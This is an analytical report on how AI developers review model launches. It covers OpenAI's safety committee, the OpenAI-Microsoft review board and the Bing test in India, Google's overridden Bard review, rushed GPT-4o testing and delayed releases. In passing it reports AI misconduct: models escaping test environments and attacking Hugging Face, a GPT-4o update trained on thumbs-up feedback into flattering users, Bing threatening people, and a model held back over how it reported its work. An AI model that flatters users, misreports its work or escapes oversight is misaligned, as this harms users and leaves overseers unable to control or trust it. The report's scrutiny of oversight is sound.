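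The committee's powers before a launch are even less clear. Not For Private Gain couldn't find out whether, before models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, anyone had told the committee that models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety practices in both model development and deployment, so its approval right might extend to training and testing. But the memorandum expressly mentions only a halt to release, not to internal use. OpenAI's November 2026 post mentioned oversight by the committee but not approval.

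### Paul Christiano and the first annual report

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked for the US government on evaluating frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer on Group's board, like Kolter.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He was encouraged that the committee's other members took the problem seriously. He wanted the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a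 standard that two unnamed, undated delays don't meet.

Christiano is better placed than most directors to notice a missing test, but adding him doesn't solve the shortage of time. He is still a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. If the committee's other members have stayed on, it now has five members, three of whom also sit on Group's board. If it decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need one of those three votes to halt a launch.

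Christiano's appointment also seems to meet a late October 2026 deadline for OpenAI to have a second Foundation director who didn't sit on Group's board. Delaware asked only for two such directors, including Kolter. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which suggests somebody would give up a seat on Group's board. Nobody had to, because Christiano was new. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, still counts the requirement as met, "but just barely". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

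Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but a year had passed by late October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by mid-November. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to use the report to explain when and how the committee had delayed models, what staff and funding the committee has, and what the contract says. OpenAI could report progress in other ways without answering any of these questions.

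A court may get some answers first. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Bonta had described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Kolter had refused to tell a reporter whether his committee had ever delayed a release, but he answered that question when he had to testify in a lawsuit.

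## The joint review board of OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2021, before the Safety and Security Committee existed, OpenAI and Microsoft set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to examine frontier models before release. Witnesses at the Musk trial and several news organisations have since said that Microsoft tested a model on the public without the board's approval, and that Altman gave colleagues wrong information about what the board had approved or needed to see. Press accounts often treat these events as one, but the episodes involve different people, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

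### What Microsoft disclosed about the board

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the search engine Bing, and sells access to them through its cloud service, Azure. A model can reach the public through either company, and the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) let both examine it before release.

Microsoft (2023) described the board in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably includes putting an OpenAI model into a Microsoft product. Staff prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The evidence included adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations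 where appropriate. Microsoft wrote that the companies had put several frontier models through this process, including GPT-4.

Microsoft alone then ran a second review of the model inside the finished product. A chatbot in a search engine has its own instructions and filters, so it may behave differently from the model that the joint board examined.

Microsoft's description of the board does not name its members or give the thresholds, a voting rule or a way to settle disagreements between the companies, and neither company appears to have published these details elsewhere. The same paper does name the two chairs of Microsoft's own Responsible AI Council, Microsoft president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott.

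The paper also leaves the board's power unclear. Microsoft wrote of a "review" without specifying whether a launch had to wait for the board's agreement. Former OpenAI employees and a Microsoft spokesman have spoken of the board or its predecessor approving releases, which suggests that releases needed its approval. But people also use "approval" to describe advice that everyone normally follows.

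### The Bing test in India

On 23 November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support site that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Sidney, more often spelled Sydney, was the code name of the Bing chatbot that Microsoft announced the following February. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) reported that Microsoft had been testing the chatbot publicly in India, and that the complaint closely resembled later ones about rude or disturbing replies in long conversations. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, had drawn attention to the complaint. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought Microsoft had also tested the chatbot in Indonesia.

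The complaint is good evidence that members of the public were talking to a Microsoft chatbot in November 2022. It doesn't establish which model the chatbot used or whether the DSB had approved the test, and the later dispute was about both.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, raised the matter publicly in a June 2024 New York Times report, which the NZ Herald also carried. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new Bing being tested in India contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval for the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. He was repeating what colleagues had told him, and he wasn't under oath.

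Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft's denial made Kokotajlo's claim look weak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. Nearly two years later, in April 2026, an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in the New Yorker again described a GPT-4 test in India without the board's clearance. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

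If this second-hand report of the confirmation is accurate, Microsoft's 2024 denial was wrong about the most important fact. It was not necessarily a lie, since the spokesman may have been repeating what colleagues told him. Confirming which model Microsoft used also doesn't establish whether the board had approved the test.

Shaw's reference to a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 paper, which dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through them. The companies may have renamed or reorganised the board in between. But by Microsoft's own dates, some joint process already existed when the Indian test began, so Microsoft could hardly argue that it had no one to consult.

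The best evidence about approval comes from Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024. She testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Campbell was under oath, but she worked for OpenAI, not Microsoft, so she may have learned of the test from colleagues, as Kokotajlo did. Her testimony and Microsoft's reported confirmation together make it likely that this was a bypass, a launch without a required review.

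OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. Windows Central, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that an employee told an independent director about it after a board meeting that Altman had attended. Madhyamam identifies the director as Tasha McCauley and says Altman hadn't mentioned the test during the meeting.

This looks bad for Altman only if he already knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. If so, he may have had nothing to tell the directors. But Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, so somebody at OpenAI must have known beforehand. Junior staff may have given the advice without telling Altman, or the article may be confusing the test with the launch of the Bing chatbot three months later, which OpenAI also reportedly advised against.

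The jury saw parts of a video deposition by McCauley, who testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. That sworn statement is about Altman's candour in general, while the story of how she heard about India comes from journalists.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". If so, Microsoft faced no consequences for skipping the board, and its staff had little reason to expect any if it did so again.

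### OpenAI's warning about the Bing chatbot

Before Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023, OpenAI warned it to move slowly and said that reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange responses might take time, but Microsoft went ahead. The Wall Street Journal reported the warning in June 2023, and Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) summarised the report.

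Its users soon got such responses when conversations ran long. At times the chatbot threatened people or professed love for them. Within days Microsoft limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. The user in India had complained about much the same behaviour three months earlier. A reviewer who knew of that complaint could have approved the launch on condition that Microsoft first limit the length of conversations, which would have taken very little time.

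Microsoft examined the product before launch. Smith, its president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and worked on ways to reduce them, Semafor reported. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft described extensive adversarial testing of the model with OpenAI, followed by many rounds of testing on the chatbot itself. Microsoft judged this work sufficient, although OpenAI reportedly thought the product needed more time.

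The Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4. Peters reported in *The Bing AI bot has been secretly running GPT-4* that Microsoft confirmed this in March 2023, on the day OpenAI announced the model. People trying Bing had been using a version "customized for search" for the previous six weeks.

If Shaw was right that a joint body approved the early-2023 release, then OpenAI warned against a launch that its own representatives may have helped to approve. The warning, which was only a recommendation, may have come from staff who weren't on the board, or it may have concerned quality while the board considered only severe harm. OpenAI's representatives might also have voted against the launch and lost. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without the board's membership, voting rule or minutes.

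### Three features for GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter.

Unlike in the Indian test, the committee was evidently doing its job here. If Hagey's account is right, the fault was that Altman told the directors who were supposed to oversee him the wrong result. OpenAI bypassed the committee only if it also released the other two features before the committee approved them.

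Altman may have made an honest mistake. Suppose a review board approves one feature outright, approves another subject to extra filters, and is still discussing a third. A hurried chief executive might tell the directors that all three are cleared to launch. He would be wrong about two of them without meaning to deceive, but the error would matter as much as a lie to a director who relied on it. The joint review board's written decisions would show how far Altman's statement departed from them, but neither company appears to have published any.

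In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors in an attempt to force her off the board, and OpenAI didn't respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. At the 2026 trial she testified that Altman had shown a pattern of poor candour, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. These statements make it more plausible that the committee approved one feature out of three, but they are about other matters, so that claim should count as reported, not confirmed.

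Toner could correct Altman's claim only because she checked it. A director who took his word would have believed that the joint committee had cleared all three features. Much of the board's real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, would have passed to whoever reported the committee's decisions.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the disputed exemption

The strongest testimony about the DSB came from Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. In a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model didn't have to go through the board. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

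When a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

Murati witnessed both conversations first-hand, so her evidence is much stronger than Kokotajlo's about India. Her evidence about Altman's intentions is weaker. She could testify to what he told her and that Kwon's account differed, but her "no" was an opinion about Altman's honesty. Altman might have misunderstood legal advice or presented a tentative answer as a firm one. Kwon is best placed to explain what the legal department concluded.

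Murati also had reasons to slant her account for or against Altman. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI, and she testified that Altman had undermined her when she worked for him. But Particle reports that she supported his return after the directors dismissed him in November 2023, because she feared the company would fall apart. Lying under oath would have exposed her to prosecution for perjury, and Kwon could have contradicted her.

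The model's name seems to have come from reporters rather than Murati. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits the New Yorker with identifying it as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. A lawyer's contention isn't evidence, and Murati's quoted testimony doesn't establish that the release skipped a review. She described a false claim that the model was exempt, but the model could still have gone to the board after she discovered the discrepancy.

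Altman testified on 12 May. He denied Musk's central claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That denial doesn't address Murati's account, and it is unclear whether he or OpenAI has ever responded to it directly.

An exemption could have been legitimate, because Microsoft's paper tied the board's reviews to capability thresholds, and a revised version of a model that the board had already examined might not cross a new one. But the paper doesn't explain who decides whether a model needs a review. If OpenAI's lawyers could decide this alone, OpenAI could keep a model from the joint board, and Microsoft's members might never find out that there had been anything to discuss.

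### Whether it matters if the model is safe

Campbell conceded that the model in the Indian test didn't present a huge risk. She still objected to Microsoft skipping the review because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She wanted safety processes that people at the company knew were "being followed reliably".

Her argument depends on habits carrying over from one model to the next. Suppose that Brackwater releases ten harmless models and then a dangerous one, that each review takes a week, and that a review would catch the danger half the time. If staff review the first ten models, there is a 5% chance that they will skip the eleventh review. If they get used to skipping reviews, the chance rises to 25%. Ten weeks of apparently pointless reviews therefore lower the chance of launching the dangerous model by 10 percentage points (half of 20). Most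 people would accept that delay if the danger were serious. If skipping the early reviews had no effect on later behaviour, the ten weeks would achieve almost nothing.

Nobody has measured this effect at an AI company, and the history of the DSB is weak evidence for it. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo came after the Indian test, but Microsoft ran the test and the dispute took place inside OpenAI. Altman may have wanted to avoid a review for reasons unrelated to what Microsoft had got away with the year before.

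A better argument, which doesn't depend on any theory about habits, is that people usually decide a model is low-risk before anyone has reviewed it, and they are sometimes wrong. If Brackwater skips the review whenever its engineers feel confident, it will also skip it when they feel confident about a dangerous model. Bing is a small-scale example. GPT-4 was not a catastrophe, but the chatbot built on it behaved badly enough to embarrass Microsoft around the world, and people in India had seen signs of the trouble before the launch.

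If reviewers must check every trivial update, however, they have less time for the models that matter and may start to approve documents they haven't read. OpenAI's 2025 framework exempts releases with no plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Such an exemption needn't set a bad precedent if the rules allow it, someone outside the launch team grants it, and that person records the reason before the launch.

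Campbell's objection therefore applies more strongly to the Indian test than to a properly granted exemption. On her account, nobody with the authority to exempt the model had done so. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, took a similarly strict view of GPT-4 Turbo. He testified that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume those facts, so his testimony is not evidence that they happened.

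A limited release such as the Indian test can serve as a safeguard only if somebody collects the results and acts on them. According to the New Yorker, the users didn't know they were trying GPT-4.

### Two companies and one model

When a review group inside a company refuses a launch, the chief executive can enforce the refusal by ordering employees to stop. No single executive could do this for the joint board at both companies, because Altman couldn't give orders to Microsoft's engineers, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, couldn't give them to OpenAI's.

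Imagine that Brackwater shares its model with a search company, Tarn, and that their joint board refuses to let Tarn use the model in its search engine, but Tarn launches it anyway. Brackwater could cut off Tarn's access if the model ran on Brackwater's computers, but not if Tarn had its own copy. It could sue if the contract made the board's refusals binding, but a court might take months to rule. It could also refuse to share the next model, but it would then lose Tarn's money.

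OpenAI would have found that last step especially hard. It developed its frontier models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in it in 2023. Microsoft was in a much stronger position to enforce a refusal than OpenAI was. This may help explain why the board reportedly did nothing after the Indian test, although it is possible that its members looked at the evidence and weren't worried.

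The voting rule matters more on a joint board than on most committees. Suppose that each company has three members, who vote together. If a launch needs four votes in favour, either company can block it. If a refusal needs four votes, the board can stop a launch only if both companies vote against it. Neither company appears to have disclosed which rule, if either, the DSB used.

OpenAI and Microsoft also competed for users, with ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot. Each could suspect that the other's safety concerns were partly commercial, and a warning is easier to dismiss when the company giving it would gain from a delay. Board members might also have been reluctant to block each other's launches, in the hope of getting the same treatment for their own.

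In one respect, a joint board should be more independent than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because OpenAI's management presumably can't choose or replace Microsoft's representatives. A Microsoft engineer could tell Altman that a model wasn't ready without worrying about her job. This advantage disappears if the board never sees the model, which reportedly happened in India and, according to Murati, nearly happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

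The board also reviewed only part of the product users would get. OpenAI's staff knew GPT-4 best, but Microsoft customised it for search and then did the final product review itself. If the strange behaviour came from Microsoft's changes, OpenAI's members could have approved GPT-4 in good faith and still had no formal say over the chatbot that threatened people.

It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. The witnesses at the trial described events from 2022 and 2023, and the companies revised their partnership in 2025 and again in 2026. The launch rules that each company published in early 2025 leave the decision to its own executives and do not require a joint board's approval. That suggests the board had become less important by then, but the companies could have kept it under a private contract. A list of current members or a dated decision on a recent model would show that it still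 meets. It is also unclear whether other AI developers share a review board with the cloud companies that sell their models.

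## Reviews that were overruled, rushed or never triggered

Microsoft appears to have tested GPT-4 in India without the review that its joint board with OpenAI was supposed to conduct. Executives can also overrule reviewers who object to a launch, set a launch date so close that reviewers have little chance of finding anything wrong, or classify the release as needing only a light review or none.

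These failures differ in how easily an outsider can prove them. To prove that a company launched a model before a required review, an outsider needs only the rule and the dates of the review and the launch. Proving an override requires a record of what the reviewers advised, which companies rarely publish. To show that a review was too short, an outsider has to estimate how long a good one would have taken. A doubtful classification may be the hardest to challenge, because the company can follow all its rules and still release a model that nobody has examined closely.

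### Bypass

In a bypass, the company skips a required review altogether. The Indian test is the best-supported case, and GPT-4 Turbo remains an unproven one.

Less obvious bypasses may be more common. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote guidelines for the company's AI work, but five current and former employees said Microsoft didn't consistently enforce or follow them, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times report. Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, replied that Microsoft's commitment to responsible AI "remains steadfast".

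Two Google employees said that ethics reviews of the company's products were almost entirely voluntary, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The exceptions included research papers, some work at Google Cloud, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. A team that launched any other product without an ethics review had not skipped a required one. A company's claim that it has never skipped a required review is therefore reassuring only if it requires reviews of most things that could do harm.

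### Override: Google's Bard

Google rushed its review of the chatbot Bard, which it launched in March 2023, to catch up with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten the assessment of potential harms.

Jen Gennai directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, which reviewed products against the company's AI principles. Google scored products on their readiness for release in several categories. In December 2022, Gennai told her staff that products would still need to score 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, according to Bloomberg. She also told them that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had called releasing AI products a company priority and had told senior executives,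 "Let's get in line."

In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They recommended blocking the launch because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

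Gennai disputed part of this. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She also said reviewers weren't supposed to give a view on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that senior leaders in product, research and business decided to approve a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

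Gennai's account is compatible with the central allegation, that she removed the recommendation. The two sides disagree about whether the edited document was milder than the original, and Google could settle that by publishing both versions. It is also unclear whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to block the launch. Either they knew and overrode the reviewers, or Gennai had in effect done so on their behalf and they approved Bard without learning of the objection.

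Calling Bard an experiment also limited the reviewers, who by Gennai's account could list its risks but not advise against releasing it. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of a product with that label. *An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023), an official explainer, still described the chatbot as "an early experiment" in October, seven months after the launch.

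Google said it had limited Bard's first release because of internal debates about the risks. If so, the reviewers' objection changed how Google launched Bard, although it didn't stop the launch.

### Override: the sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

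OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved the update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them had said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

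The testers had little evidence to set against those results. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about the model's tone and style, and the company had no specific test for it. The testers also had no rule to rely on, because the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had been extending its tests to problems such as hallucination and deception, but used these more to track progress than to block releases. To stop the update, someone would have had to hold back a model that had passed its tests and pleased its users, based on a few colleagues' impressions.

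The favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users gave the model's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the A/B test then judged the finished model partly by the same kind of feedback. A flattering model would do well on both. OpenAI's early assessment was that the added reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The automated tests couldn't detect the sycophancy because none of them measured it.

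According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because people who tried it came back more often. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, managers overrode a specific warning rather than the vague one OpenAI describes. Discounting a vague warning is barely an override, since a tester who says a model feels off hasn't necessarily asked anyone to stop the release.

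By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then said it would start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and would act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. By the release of GPT-5.1, it was testing before launch how its models responded to users who showed signs of delusions or mania, and whether the models encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence. The change seems to have had some effect, because in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over how the model reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing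 new model over safety concerns*.

Under the new rule, a tester who dislikes a model's manner can cite a written commitment, but management still decides how strong that impression must be to outweigh the numbers.

OpenAI published its own account within days of the rollback, but an alleged override at Meta became public only through a lawsuit, two years after the launch. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in court and Reuters described in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls, which employees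 had "pushed hard" for.

Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". The filing cites no messages by Zuckerberg, according to Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, so the evidence of what he decided comes from other people's descriptions. The evidence that safety staff objected is stronger because the filing quotes their own messages.

### Too little time

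A review is too short if reviewers can't finish the necessary checks, or act on the results, before launch. The best-known example is the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had published the previous December.

Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. According to the July 2024 report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

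OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively and held back some multimedia features for more safety work. An anonymous member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed". He said a week was enough to complete them, but that this was "just not the best way to do it".

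The two sides therefore agree on how long the tests lasted but disagree about whether that was enough. In OpenAI's favour, the team had prepared for weeks. It held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made it easier to object, because a tester who found a problem would have been asking the company to swap models, not to cancel a public launch.

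The fallback also makes the party look less damning, since OpenAI would have had something to launch either way. But the fallback could help only if someone noticed the problem in time. A company can run more tests in a week by hiring more testers, but understanding a strange result is harder to speed up. If a tester finds on the fifth day that the model gives oddly good answers about a pathogen, she may need another two weeks to find out whether those answers would help anyone make a weapon. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to interpret the results.

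Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's frontier launches. In October 2026, more than two years after Held's statement, he wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

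By then, haste had also made the testing itself more dangerous. In late 2025 or early 2026, months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times report, adds that the employees said OpenAI introduced no further security measures in response. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company took all such concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

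The journalists saw the messages, which is good evidence that the warning existed. The evidence that it would have prevented the attack is weaker, because nobody has shown that the monitoring these employees wanted would have caught the models in time. The executives overrode a specific objection, but it was about how to run the tests, not whether to launch. The harm from a tighter schedule usually comes after release, from a danger that reviewers missed, but these models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

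### Classifying a release so that no review is due

A company can also decide that its review rules don't cover a release, or that lighter rules apply. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to developers building on its models, not to ChatGPT users (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). It published no system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model.

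Critics objected to the missing report. GPT-4.1 was more than a minor revision, since it scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on a software engineering test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. Willison noted that it also beat GPT-4.5, another recent OpenAI model, at coding.

OpenAI had a reasonable case that GPT-4.1 was safe. It launched o3, a reasoning model, in the same week, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* records that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and found o3 below the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If o3 was at least as capable as GPT-4.1 in those three areas, GPT-4.1 was below the threshold too. But GPT-4.1 had no system card, so readers had to take that assumption on trust.

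OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly without publishing a system card. But whether it classes a model as frontier can affect the testing as well as the paperwork. In its account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI said that it checks "potentially frontier models" for the ability to cause severe harm, and that it reserves adversarial testing for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. It had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, but concluded afterwards that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

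Small changes can also add up without triggering a review. Suppose Brackwater reviews a new model only if it is at least 10% more capable than the one before, on whatever scale the company uses. If it releases ten updates, each 5% more capable than the last, none triggers a review, but the tenth is 63% more capable than the model the reviewers examined. Brackwater could fix this by comparing each update with the last model it reviewed instead of the last one it released.

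Classification matters just as much at the top of the scale, where a higher rating can oblige a company to stop work. After the attack on Hugging Face, safety experts argued that the models responsible may have reached a level of danger at which OpenAI's own rules required it to pause their development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). An earlier dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex, was also about what those rules required. In such cases, the company itself decides whether its model has reached the level at which it must stop work.

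### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose Brackwater's head of safety thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model will cause a serious incident in its first year. She asks for a month's delay to improve a filter. The chief executive reads her report, questions her for two hours, decides the risk is closer to 1%, and launches on time. Nothing goes wrong in the following year.

He will probably feel vindicated, but he has learned very little. The head of safety's estimate gave a 90% chance of a quiet year, and his gave 99%. An observer who at first thought each of them equally likely to be right should now give her a 48% chance (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99)). If they disagreed in the same way over ten separate models and all ten had a quiet year, her chance would still be 28%. A serious incident after the first launch would have raised it from 50% to 91%.

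Whether he made a mistake also depends on the costs. Suppose a month's delay costs $20 million, a serious incident costs $500 million, and the better filter would halve the risk of an incident. The delay is then worthwhile if the risk is above 8%, because half of 8% of $500 million is $20 million. On her estimate of 10%, the delay would have saved $25 million on average, and on his estimate of 1%, only $2.5 million. So the override was a mistake if the evidence on the day of the launch pointed to a risk above 8%, even though no incident followed. If the evidence pointed to 1%, he was right to launch, and would have been right even if an incident had followed.

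The best way to find out whether the reviewer was right is to run her tests after the launch. If she predicted that users could get round the old filter by splitting a dangerous question into harmless parts, Brackwater can try that on the released version. It can also search its logs for customers who got past the filter without doing harm. The chief executive's reasons would help too, if he wrote them down beforehand, because they would show whether he answered her objection or wrote only that forty customers were waiting. If he claimed that the filter stops split questions, somebody can check that claim.

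Google was pleased with Bard's "early reception" and said users widely recognised how cautiously it had released the chatbot, according to Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023). That is a poor answer to reviewers who had warned of dangerous statements, because people may like bad advice and never find out that it was bad. Before the launch, one employee had complained that Bard's suggestions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. Google could have asked the released version the same questions and published the answers.

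## Cases in which a release was postponed or stopped

Google kept the model behind Bard from the public for nearly two years before it launched Bard over the objection of two reviewers. Other developers have held models back for weeks or months, and OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. A delay is usually easy to establish because the company announced it, but it is much harder to find out who inside the company asked for the delay and whether the company had other reasons to wait.

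### Early cases

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August while watching for misuse, and the full model in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI presented the delay as a decision by the whole company. Some researchers suspected that the company was seeking publicity.

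Google introduced its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public release, but the Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had refused because the technology didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers posed a bigger reputational risk to the company than to a start-up. Three months later Google launched Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. Google had kept working on the model, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT's success did more to end the delay than any improvement in safety.

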